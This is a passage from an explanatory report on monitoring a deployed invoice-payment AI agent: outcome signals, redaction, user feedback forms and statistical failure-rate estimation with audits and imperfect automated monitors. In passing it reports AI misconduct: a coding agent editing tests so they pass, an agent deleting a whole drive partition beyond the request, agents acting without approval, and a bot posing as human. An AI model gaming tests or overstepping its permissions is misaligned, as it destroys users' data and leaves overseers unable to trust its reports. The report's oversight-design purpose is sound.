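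These outcomes are often more informative than the agent's status report because they are based on different information. In the Harlow run, the closing message reflected the agent's own choice of supplier, while a reversal would result from the unpaid supplier's complaint. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that traditional programs usually raise an error where they fail, while an early mistake by an agent may have no visible effect until many steps later. The paper points to test suites that check the resulting state of a system as well as the agent's final output, and outcome signals apply the same idea to live work.

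Some outcomes are known much sooner than others. The teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed could check coding agents quickly by compiling the code and running tests, but learned about errors in insurance work only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. If wrong payments take three weeks to come to light, last week's bookings will look better than last month's because fewer of their errors have been found. The firm should therefore compare weeks over the same follow-up period, for example by counting reversals within 30 days of each booking.

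A reversal doesn't prove that the agent failed. The supplier may have sent the same invoice twice, and a software team may revert good code because its plans changed. Reason codes help distinguish these cases if clerks fill them in properly. Some failures produce no signal. A wrong payment may go unnoticed, and a customer who gets a useless answer may give up instead of reopening the ticket. Tests cover only what their writers thought of, and a coding agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code. Interruptions and undone actions are also useful evidence, although they show a user's judgement rather than a final outcome.

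The firm can attach these results to the original run. OpenTelemetry has fields for an evaluation's label, such as "pass" or "fail", and its score, and neither needs to contain text from the invoice.

### Which failures leave a mark

A loop is the easiest failure to see because the agent calls the same tool repeatedly, which raises the number of steps, the duration and the cost. An invoice with 80 lines can produce a similar pattern. To tell the two apart without showing the firm the content, the logging program can compute a fingerprint of each tool input, using a secret key that it creates for the run and deletes afterwards. Identical fingerprints suggest a loop, since the lines of a long invoice would usually produce different ones.

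A tool error appears in the record only if the tool reports it. Time-outs and refused connections show up in the status field, but Li and Guo tested live services and found that many invalid requests returned an ordinary success code. A sudden rise in empty results can reveal some of these cases if the record includes the number of items returned.

A wrong but well-formed result is harder to detect. The number of matches was a clue in the Harlow run, but if the agent had found the right supplier and misread €4,180 as €4,810, every field could have looked normal. To catch such an error, the firm has to rely on later outcomes or on a check that runs inside the client's system and sends out only "amount matches invoice: no". Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations. If so, better metadata will reveal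 more failures but not all of them.

Action records can show that an agent exceeded its authority if it broke a rule about which tools it may use or in what order. The firm can look for a payment with no permission record, or one that went ahead after a clerk refused it. Pan, Hong and Xie compare an agent to a junior operator with written instructions, and recommend turning those instructions into permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. Records from these checks are more trustworthy than the agent's own statement that it had approval. But an approved payment to a fraudster's account will still look normal in these records.

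A gradual decline in an agent's performance doesn't show up in any single run. It may happen as clients send more photographed receipts, or as a supplier database fills with duplicates. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and classed only 14 as mainly about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

The firm can track the share of payments that clients reverse, broken down by agent version and client. Suppose closed clients normally reverse 1% of their 8,000 weekly payments, or 80. If errors were independent, that number would typically vary by about 9 from week to week by chance, so a rise to 100 would be worth investigating. An average client with 400 weekly payments would normally have 4 reversals, give or take 2, so its count would have to double to stand out as clearly. Failures also tend to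 come in clusters, because one bad update or one odd batch of invoices can cause many at once. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend statistical models that allow for this extra variation. Without them, the firm would raise too many false alarms.

### Removing personal data from text

If the contract allows the firm to keep text but not personal details, software can remove those details, but it must do so before the text is stored. Simple rules find items with a fixed form, such as email addresses and bank account numbers, and the check digits in account numbers help confirm a match. Names and postal addresses have no fixed form, so the software needs lists of known names or a language model that judges from context. It then deletes each item or replaces it with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]". The hook in the OpenTelemetry conventions is one place to do this, because it can modify messages before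 anything records them.

Even if the software misses few personal details, many documents can still contain at least one. Suppose an invoice contains six personal details and the software has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It would find all six about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so roughly one invoice in four would keep at least one detail. At 99% per detail, about 6% of invoices would still keep at least one, or about 700 of the 12,000 that open clients process each week.

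A vendor's accuracy figure holds for the documents on which the vendor tested its software. The software may do worse on faint scans, handwritten notes and names from other languages. To check, the firm should have an authorised person mark every personal detail in a sample of real invoices and compare these marks with the software's. If the software misses none of 300 independently chosen details, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. It should report misses for names, account numbers and addresses separately, because a good result on account numbers can hide a poor one on names.

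Redaction can also remove the evidence of a failure. If "Harlow Print" and "Harlow Printing Services" both become "[COMPANY]", a reviewer can't see that the agent paid the wrong one. Numbered placeholders, such as "[COMPANY 1]" on the invoice and "[COMPANY 2]" in the booking, reveal the mismatch but not its cause, which was the similarity of the two names. The redaction software can record that similarity by comparing the names before it removes them and storing "names differ; first word identical". The software can also remove too much. If it mistakes a supplier number for a telephone number, the reviewer loses the field she most needs.

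Removing personal data also does not make a document safe to share. An invoice for "legal advice on the planned purchase of our largest competitor" names nobody, but the client would want to keep it secret. An invoice for "treatment of the mayor's knee" identifies a person without using a name. For closed clients, it is therefore better to leave the text where it is than to redact and share it.

### Identifying people from times and activity

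Timestamps can identify someone, a risk that Rao and colleagues raised. An average client of the invoice agent runs 400 tasks a week. If its clerks work 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, and the tasks arrive at random, about 87% of tasks are the only one in their minute. A supplier who received an automatic payment notice at 09:14 could find the matching record. If that record also carries a permanent code for the clerk, the supplier can follow everything else she did, including when she started work, how long her breaks lasted and how quickly she approved payments.

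Her habits can identify her even without such a notice. If only one clerk works on Saturdays, every Saturday record is hers, and a colleague who knows the rota can work this out without technical skill. Under the GDPR, data is still personal if somebody can use additional information to link it to a person, even if a code has replaced the name.

The firm should first remove identifiers it doesn't need. Niemi notes that every event from Claude Code and Cowork includes the user's email address. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, Claude Code also attached session and account identifiers by default, though each could be turned off. To count the clerks who had trouble, the firm can identify each one by a random code that changes every week, while the client keeps the list that links codes to people. Computing the code from the email address alone is not enough, because anyone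 who guesses the address can compute the same code.

Recording less precise times also helps. An average client has about eight tasks an hour, so giving only the hour doesn't identify a single task. The record of the Harlow run therefore gives the hour and the seconds since the start, but not the exact time. If an hour has only one task, rounding doesn't help, so the firm should combine hours until each group contains several tasks and more than one clerk. When it publishes totals, it can add a little random noise to the counts.

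Each of these measures makes some diagnosis harder. Engineers need exact times to connect a burst of errors with a two-minute outage, and a weekly code keeps them from seeing that the same clerk has had trouble for two months. The firm can keep exact times for a week, with tighter access, and then round them for the rest of the six months. It can also ask the client to look up a code when it has a specific fault to investigate. The firm should state in the contract that it won't use the records to assess individual clerks, because a clerk who expects her boss to see how often she corrects the agent may stop correcting it.

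## Collecting feedback from users

A clerk who corrects the agent knows what she wanted it to do, which the firm's records don't show. At a closed client, she is also allowed to read the invoice and the booking, but the firm isn't. If she reports that the agent paid the wrong supplier, her report may be the only information about that run that the firm can lawfully get. At an open client, a reviewer could find the same error without her report.

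Users' comments can also contain information that software wouldn't work out from the conversation alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two language models to revise unsatisfactory answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem the user had raised in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. A third model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with human checks on these conversations, so the percentages are rough. In a second test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping one name for a related one. Simulated comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96%, and the third model's verdicts were much closer to human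 judgement.

The same experiment gives a reason not to replace users with an automated monitor. The researchers took the real cases in which only the revision made with the comment had solved the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

### Kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a bug report or a complaint. Implicit feedback is user behaviour from which others infer a judgement, such as interrupting the agent, undoing its work, rephrasing a request or abandoning the task.

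Most research on feedback is about chatbots, whose users read each answer as it appears. The invoice agent works largely unattended, booking payments as invoices arrive, and a clerk may not look at the ledger until days later. By then it is too late to interrupt the run, and she has no request to rephrase if she never typed one.

| Feedback | What it can show | Weakness when the agent works unattended | Does the firm need to read text? |
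|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked one result | The clerk may rate the closing message before anyone knows who received the money | No |
| Explicit: survey | General satisfaction over many tasks | Seldom points to a particular run | Not if the answers are multiple choice |
| Explicit: error report | Which run failed, and how | Depends on somebody noticing the error | Not if the form offers categories |
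| Explicit: complaint to the client or to support | Harm that reached somebody, perhaps outside the client | Often comes late and without a run number | Usually |
| Explicit: refusing an action | Which proposed step the user rejected | Covers only the steps that need approval | No |
| Implicit: interrupting | That the user wanted the agent to stop | Needs someone to be watching | No |
| Implicit: undoing or editing | That the result didn't stand | The user may simply have changed her mind | No |
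| Implicit: rephrasing or complaining in a later message | What was missing from the first attempt | Few runs have any later message | Yes, or software must read it |
| Implicit: abandoning | Possibly that the user gave up | A satisfied user also leaves | No |

For the invoice agent, error reports and undone bookings are the most useful feedback, because a clerk can report an error or undo a booking long after the run. Refused actions also help where the client's rules require approval.

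### How often people press the button

Very few users rate what an AI system does for them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding agent inside Google over nine weeks. The sample covered 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests, and about 36,000 of their messages in 6,300 conversations. The developers used the thumbs buttons on 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations included a rating. The researchers attribute this to developers lacking the motivation to stop work and rate a tool.

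If clerks at the invoice firm's closed clients rated 2% of their 8,000 weekly tasks, the firm would receive 160 ratings a week. About 160 of the 8,000 tasks fail, so if clerks chose what to rate at random, only about three ratings would concern a failed task. Clerks would probably rate failed tasks more often than successful ones, which would help the firm find errors. But it would also distort any failure rate calculated from the ratings, unless the firm corrected for who reports.

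Asking more insistently may not help. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys and other automated requests, or respond only if they are unhappy. This is one practitioner's experience and isn't supported by response rates. According to literature that Rao and colleagues cite, people may also stay silent because reporting takes too much effort or because they don't know they can do it. If a survey appeared after every booking, clerks might also close it without reading it.

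*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, cautions that people who press the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group and may be more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or notably bad. A high share of positive ratings therefore doesn't show that ordinary runs went well.

Ratings also contain little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research that found thumbs ratings and short replies noisy, sparse and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer. It criticises developers for collecting feedback as labels without asking why users so rarely explain what went wrong. The firm couldn't tell from a thumbs-down on the Harlow booking whether the agent had chosen the wrong supplier, misread the amount or taken too long.

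### Inferring dissatisfaction from later messages

Users who ignore feedback buttons often react in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found such feedback in up to about 30% of hand-labelled conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorted feedback into one positive category and four negative ones. In the negative categories, the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing.

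Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback. In their sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. This doesn't show how many users were dissatisfied, because the sample included only conversations with a second message, whereas most WildChat conversations end after the first answer, and the labelling scheme counts a request for more detail as negative feedback.

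Nam and colleagues instead used a language model to score the emotional tone of every message a developer sent after the first. A second step removed pasted error logs, which the model had often misclassified as complaints. About 7% of all messages scored negative and 1% positive, giving more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs buttons. The scores matched human labels in 75% of the messages the researchers checked and in 85% of the negative ones. Since the model labeled most messages neutral, even a modest error rate in that group could mean that it missed many annoyed users.

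Finding feedback automatically is harder in full conversations than in selected excerpts. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, label every message, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Newer models may well do better, but a firm that plans to rely on one should first test it on messages that people have labelled.

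A critical message doesn't always mean the agent failed. In a 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify negative comments by whether they would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it put 48% in that group. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications checked. The other comments often expressed personal preferences. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. A clerk who writes "please put the invoice number first" may likewise be stating a preference she hadn't mentioned.

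Praise is even less useful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often leave without comment. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection they saw users praising the model for complying with improper requests. At the invoice firm, an employee committing fraud would be pleased with an agent that paid his forged invoices.

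All these methods require access to the text. At a closed client, the classifier would have to run inside the client's own systems and send out only a label the client has approved in advance, such as "user reports an error: yes". Counting messages doesn't require the text, but conversation length can be misleading. In the Google study, negative conversations were longer, at about 10 turns compared with 4 for neutral ones. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) instead used long conversations as a sign of quality when choosing a chatbot's replies, and the chosen replies tended to be more controversial or unfriendly, perhaps because provocation keeps people talking. A long exchange with the invoice agent might mean that a clerk is correcting a mistake or working through a complicated invoice.

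### What an interruption means

Interruptions are attractive as feedback because the program running the agent can log them without recording any text. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which show that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newer users do but also let it act without approval in more of their sessions.

Claude Code's default settings help to explain how both trends can occur together. The agent asks for approval before each action, so new users can refuse a bad step and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users turn approvals off, watch the work and interrupt when something needs changing. They may also give the agent harder tasks. Interruptions could therefore rise because users have become more experienced, even if the agent's work hasn't got worse.

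Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other reasons had little to do with failure. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed their requirements. The published list leaves about a third of interruptions unexplained, and its largest group mixes agent errors with information that the user forgot to give. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the sessions to check Claude's sorting because of privacy limits, but they validated its classifications against internal data where they could.

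A lack of interruptions is also ambiguous. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own classification. But a user who has turned off approvals may not be watching. The typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest run for more than 45 minutes.

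People also seem to supervise difficult work less closely. Anthropic estimates that, across customers' agents, a human was involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on complex ones. A firm that relied on interruptions would therefore get less feedback on the tasks its agent is more likely to struggle with.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. If the invoice agent had asked the clerk which Harlow she meant, her answer would have prevented the error. It would also have given the firm useful feedback, because the firm could log only "clerk chose the second match" and still learn that the agent's preferred supplier was wrong. But the agent shouldn't ask about every invoice, because clerks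 who get too many questions will start clicking the top answer.

### Failures that nobody reports

Users can only report failures they notice. The most extensive study of unreported failures, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), used language models to label 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 63% of the conversations as failures. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was visible, and in 9% the signs were mixed.

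Some of the hidden failures resemble the Harlow payment. In one, which the researchers call the confidence trap, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In another, the silent mismatch, the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but the result is plausible enough that nobody objects.

The 79% figure should be read with caution, because users who said nothing may still have noticed the failure. The most common pattern was the walkaway, an abrupt end to the conversation, and some of those users surely knew that the answer was bad. Most of the conversations also contained only one user message, so the user wrote nothing after the answer that could contain a complaint. Among longer conversations, the hidden share fell to 50%. Language models assigned the labels by reading summaries of signals in the text. Two models agreed on 94% of the failure labels,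 but they could share the same mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers or replied to them. It is still unknown whether today's users notice more errors.

Users have a harder time noticing errors when an agent works unattended, and the delay can make the damage permanent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who wanted to clear one project's cache, but Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and the data was largely unrecoverable. A user will notice a missing drive soon, but the Harlow error took three weeks to surface, and by then Harlow Printing Services could have spent the money.

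Users may approve an agent's work without checking it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make users supervise software while doing their own jobs. Repeated requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. This is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers, but a clerk who approves hundreds of similar payments likely faces the same risk. The firm should not count her approvals as confirmed successes, especially if the log records 40 approvals in a minute.

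She may also like an agent that makes her less careful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on Claude conversations in which users' beliefs or actions drifted from reality while the users rated those conversations favourably. A developer relying on satisfaction scores would miss such harm or even count it as success.

Some of the people an agent harms have no feedback button because they don't use the agent, as with the two Harlow companies and the invoice agent. Others may not know that an agent is involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a bot that answered questions on Reddit for a week before anyone detected it, while readers upvoted its comments as if a person had written them. Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one person to notice, a problem Rao and colleagues raise about incident reports in general. If the agent paid every small supplier two days later than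 the large ones, each supplier would see only an ordinary payment.

The invoice firm can give suppliers a way to report problems through its clients. Each payment notice could include the invoice number, the run number, a contact at the client and a statement that software booked the payment. Harlow Printing Services would then have seen that it had been paid for an invoice it never sent, although it might still have kept quiet. If an acknowledgement with an expected payment date had been sent to the address on each invoice, Harlow Print would have known when to start asking about its payment. The client can pass the run number and the type of error to the firm without sharing the supplier's letter.

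### A report form for the invoice agent

The design below is an invented example. The feedback form should open from a button beside the ledger entry as well as from the agent's closing message, because clerks often find errors in the ledger weeks after the message has disappeared.

| Field | How the clerk fills it in | Value for diagnosis | Burden and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | The ledger entry supplies it | High: leads to the agent version and the record of each step | No effort; links her report to the run |
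| Type of failure | One click, required | High: allows counting and comparison | A few seconds; reveals the kind of error but no names or amounts |
| Can the payment still be stopped? | One click: yes, no or don't know | Low for finding the cause, high for limiting the harm | A few seconds; reveals little |
| Details | Optional text, up to 300 characters | High for failures that no category fits | Takes longer; may contain names and account numbers |
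| Trace | A separate choice, switched off at first | Highest for explaining why the agent erred | Little effort, but exposes the invoice and everyone named in it |
| Contact for questions | Optional | Useful if the report is unclear | Identifies the clerk to the firm |

The list of failure types should be short and use the clerk's words. "Wrong supplier", "wrong amount or currency", "paid twice" and "not paid" cover the ordinary errors. The firm can add "did something I hadn't asked for" and "I tried to stop it and couldn't", which match two of the categories in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. Including "correct, but I'd like it done differently" keeps preferences out of the failure count. The list also needs "something else" for faults the other options don't cover, and if clerks start choosing it often, the firm needs a new category.

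Requiring only one click will lose some detail, but fewer users would report errors if the form were longer. The firm already records the time, the tool calls and the approval, so it shouldn't ask users for them. It also shouldn't ask whose fault the error was, because a clerk who approved the wrong payment herself may then decide not to report it.

Written feedback can include personal information about people other than the user. A clerk might write, "Jana approved this while she was off with her back again," which gives the firm a colleague's health information that it doesn't need. In a short note above the feedback box, the firm can ask clerks to leave out names and bank details, and software on the clerk's computer can point out account numbers before she sends the text. Some personal details will still get through, so the firm also needs a way to delete them after they arrive.

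Submitting a report must not automatically send the trace. The user should have to tick a box to attach it, but her consent is only an additional safeguard. She can't consent for the supplier, and the client's written instructions must already allow the sharing.

The form should also state how long the firm will keep what she attaches, because users may not expect that giving feedback can extend how long their data is kept. Anthropic keeps Claude conversations that users have rated for longer than ordinary ones, according to *Who's in Charge?*. At the invoice firm's open clients, a trace is normally deleted after 30 days, but one attached to an error report would stay in the case file until a year after the case closes.

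At closed clients, the firm can't receive the trace. The same switch can instead notify the one person at the client who is allowed to read traces, and stop the client's storage from deleting that trace after 90 days. That person can look up why the agent chose account 2071 and send the firm a reason code, such as "several similar names".

**Preview.** Before the clerk sends anything, the form should show exactly what will leave the client. It should generate this preview from the data package itself so that no hidden field is left out. For the Harlow payment, with no text or trace attached, the preview is one line: "Run R-83F1C9, wrong supplier, payment can't be stopped." If the clerk is allowed to attach a trace, she should be able to remove individual steps. She could keep the search for "Harlow" and its two results, which would explain the error, and remove the invoice with its bank details.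 Most clerks would find a full trace too long to read and would click through it as they do with other approvals, so the form should offer the smallest useful selection first.

**Employers that forbid sharing.** A clerk can't waive her employer's confidentiality rules, and she shouldn't have to look them up to report an error. The client's administrator should set up the form in advance to show only the fields she may use. Some clients will allow the run number and failure type but no text. If a client won't release information about single runs, the form can send reports to the client's own staff, who pass on weekly counts by failure type and agent version. The firm could then see that wrong-supplier errors doubled after an update, but couldn't look up the runs in its own records.

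The firm needs only the run number and the failure type to find the Harlow run in its own records and ask every client to check bookings that followed the same pattern, including those nobody has complained about.

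## Estimating the failure rate from incomplete reports

The clerks' reports help the firm find particular faults, but the number of reports doesn't show how often the agent fails. Each week 400 of the agent's 20,000 tasks go wrong. Suppose clerks report 10% of these failures and 0.1% of the 19,600 successful tasks, perhaps because a correct payment looked unfamiliar. The firm then receives 40 justified reports and about 20 mistaken ones. If it divided the total of about 60 by 20,000, it would get a failure rate of 0.3%, when the true rate is 2%.

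The trend in reports can also mislead the firm. If an update doubles the failures to 800, but clerks tire of the form and report only 5% of them, the firm still gets 40 justified reports. About 19 mistaken ones bring the total to 59, so a chart of weekly reports would look the same. Conversely, a more convenient form that raised the reported share of failures from 10% to 20% would bring in about 100 reports, even if the agent worked exactly as before.

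The expected number of reports is

tasks × [f × r + (1 − f) × m]

where f is the failure rate, r is the share of failures that people report, and m is the share of successes that they report by mistake. The firm knows how many tasks and reports there were, which leaves three unknowns in one equation. Collecting reports for longer doesn't help, so the firm needs evidence from somewhere else.

Reports are still valuable for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The paper adds that this problem was unusually well suited to social media, because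 it affected all kinds of users and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects a few accounts departments would attract far less attention.

### Auditing a random sample

The firm can avoid the reporting problem by checking a random sample of runs. It draws 300 runs from the week's 12,000 open tasks, and a reviewer compares each booking with the invoice and the ledger. If she finds 6 failures, the estimated failure rate is 6/300, or 2%.

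Another 300 runs would have given a somewhat different figure, so the firm should state an interval. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval is the failure rate at which only 2.5% of such samples would contain 6 or more failures. The upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain 6 or fewer. For this audit, the interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 90 to 520 failures a week at the open clients. Monitoring teams may not usually report such ranges. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that recording the uncertainty in monitoring results is extremely important, but that people ignore it.

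If an audit of 300 runs finds no failures, the firm can be 95% confident only that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks would still pass such an audit about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The 95% upper limit after an audit without failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

An audit of 1,200 runs that found 24 failures would narrow the interval to about 1.3% to 3.0%, a little less than half as wide, but would take four times the work. Small weekly audits also don't show change well. If the failure rate doubled, the reviewer would expect 12 failures instead of 6, but chance alone often produces a difference of 4 between two such audits. The firm would do better to compare four-week totals.

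The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is too narrow if failures come in batches, because the firm learns less from 20 invoices that fail for the same reason than from 20 unrelated ones. It also doesn't account for the reviewer's mistakes. If she misses one failure in five, an agent that fails in 2% of tasks will appear to fail in 1.6%. The firm must draw the sample from all open tasks, including those that timed out or that a clerk has already corrected.

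### What the audit leaves open about closed clients

Auditors can review 60% of the agent's tasks. If 2% of those fail, they contribute 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The other 40% of tasks could all succeed or all fail, so the overall rate lies between 1.2% and 41.2%. Auditing more tasks from the reviewable 60% would make the 2% estimate more precise but leave this range almost as wide.

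To narrow the range, the firm has to state and justify its assumptions about its closed clients, even though nobody believes that every closed task fails. The figures below treat the 2% as exact.

| Assumption about closed clients | Overall failure rate | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% to 41.2% | Never |
| Their failure rate is between half and three times that of open clients | 1.6% to 3.6% | Something unusual happens, such as an update that breaks the link to an accounting system only closed clients use |
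| The agent fails equally often on the same kind of document | 2.4% in the example below | Closed clients differ in ways the metadata doesn't record, such as duplicate entries in their supplier lists |
| Their failure rate is the same as that of open clients | 2% | Clients with difficult or sensitive invoices are more likely to refuse access |

For the third assumption, suppose the agent fails on 6% of photographed invoices and 1% of digital ones at open clients, where photographs make up 20% of tasks. That gives the overall 2%. If the metadata shows that 40% of the closed clients' invoices are photographs, the firm would expect the agent to fail on 3% of those clients' tasks and 2.4% of tasks across all clients.

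Some evidence from the closed clients can narrow the range without such assumptions. If they confirm 60 separate failures in a week, the overall rate must be at least 1.5%. More complaints can only raise this lower limit, so the firm needs confirmed successes to bring the upper limit down. If closed clients compare 5,000 of their 8,000 bookings with suppliers' statements and find them correct, at most the other 3,000 can have failed, and the upper limit falls from 41.2% to 16.2%. Most companies already do some of this reconciliation for their own accounts, so asking for the weekly number of matches is a modest request.

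It is better to ask each closed client to run a small audit. If 20 closed clients each check 15 randomly chosen runs and report only the number of failures, the firm has a sample of 300 without seeing any content. Nine failures would put the closed clients' rate at 3% and the overall rate at 2.4% (95% interval roughly 1.2% to 3.6%). The firm still has to trust the clients to choose runs at random and check them carefully, so it should give them a program that draws the sample and a short written definition of a failure.

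### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

Software can check far more runs than people can, and at some closed clients it may be the only form of outside review the contract allows. But the share of runs that an automated monitor flags isn't the failure rate either, because the monitor misses some failures and flags some successes. Its sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of successful runs it leaves unflagged.

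*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction. If p is the share of all runs that the monitor flags, then

p = sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for f gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

f = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

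Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of the closed clients' 8,000 tasks. The estimated failure rate is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. That means about 208 failures, of which the monitor caught 166 and missed 42. The other 234 of its 400 flags were false alarms.

The raw flag rate can be higher or lower than the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge's raw score overstates a system's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%.

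When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to nearly every run. With 5% of runs flagged, the formula gives these failure rates:

| | Specificity 0.96 | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.70 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Sensitivity 0.80 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Sensitivity 0.90 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

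The firm has to estimate the specificity. If it ran the monitor on 300 bookings known to be correct and got 9 false alarms, the estimate would be 0.97, with a 95% interval from about 0.944 to 0.986. Across that interval, with sensitivity held at 0.80, the estimated failure rate ranges from zero to 4.6%. The firm therefore needs thousands of bookings known to be correct before the correction becomes precise. These are fairly easy to collect, since nearly all bookings are correct. Known failures are scarcer, but artificial tasks can help supply them.

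The formula can give impossible rates when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to software that checks whether recommended products exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The labelling form also showed the software's result, which may have biased the human labellers towards agreeing with it. The invoice firm's reviewers should therefore judge each booking before they see whether the monitor flagged it.

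A monitor that flags nothing is a worse problem, because the formula has no flags to scale up and gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge for agents that carry out transactions in live use. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The study also warns against mixing units. It measured sensitivity, about 0.2, as the share of defect patterns the judge caught, but it measured the flagged share per conversation turn, so its corrected figures show only the order of magnitude. If the invoice firm measures sensitivity per task, it must also count flags per task.

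The monitor also has to be better than guessing, meaning that it must flag a larger share of failures than of successes (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). If it barely does, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the estimate can vary widely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites epidemiological work showing that the variance grows as one over the square of that denominator. Other things being equal, an estimate from a monitor with a denominator of 0.2 has about 15 times the variance of an estimate from the monitor above. The language models that judged transcripts in Advani's study were not far from guessing, so correcting their verdicts this way would help little.

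To calculate an interval that accounts for all these sources of error, the firm can copy a method from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). That study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and with sensitivity and specificity redrawn to account for the small number of labels. They sampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other. The invoice firm would sample whole clients for the same reason.

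The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across all 65,704 pairs. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for the invoice firm, which can measure the monitor on open clients' runs but wants to apply the result to closed clients' runs. If closed clients send more photographs and the monitor raises more false alarms on them, the correction will count the extra alarms as failures. Labels from the closed clients' own audits would solve this. If the labels come from the same group of runs whose failure rate it wants to estimate, the firm could also skip the formula and have people check a random sample of flagged runs and another of unflagged ones. If 41.5% of the flagged runs and 0.55% of the unflagged ones were failures, the rate would be 0.05 × 41.5% + 0.95 × 0.55%, again about 2.6%.

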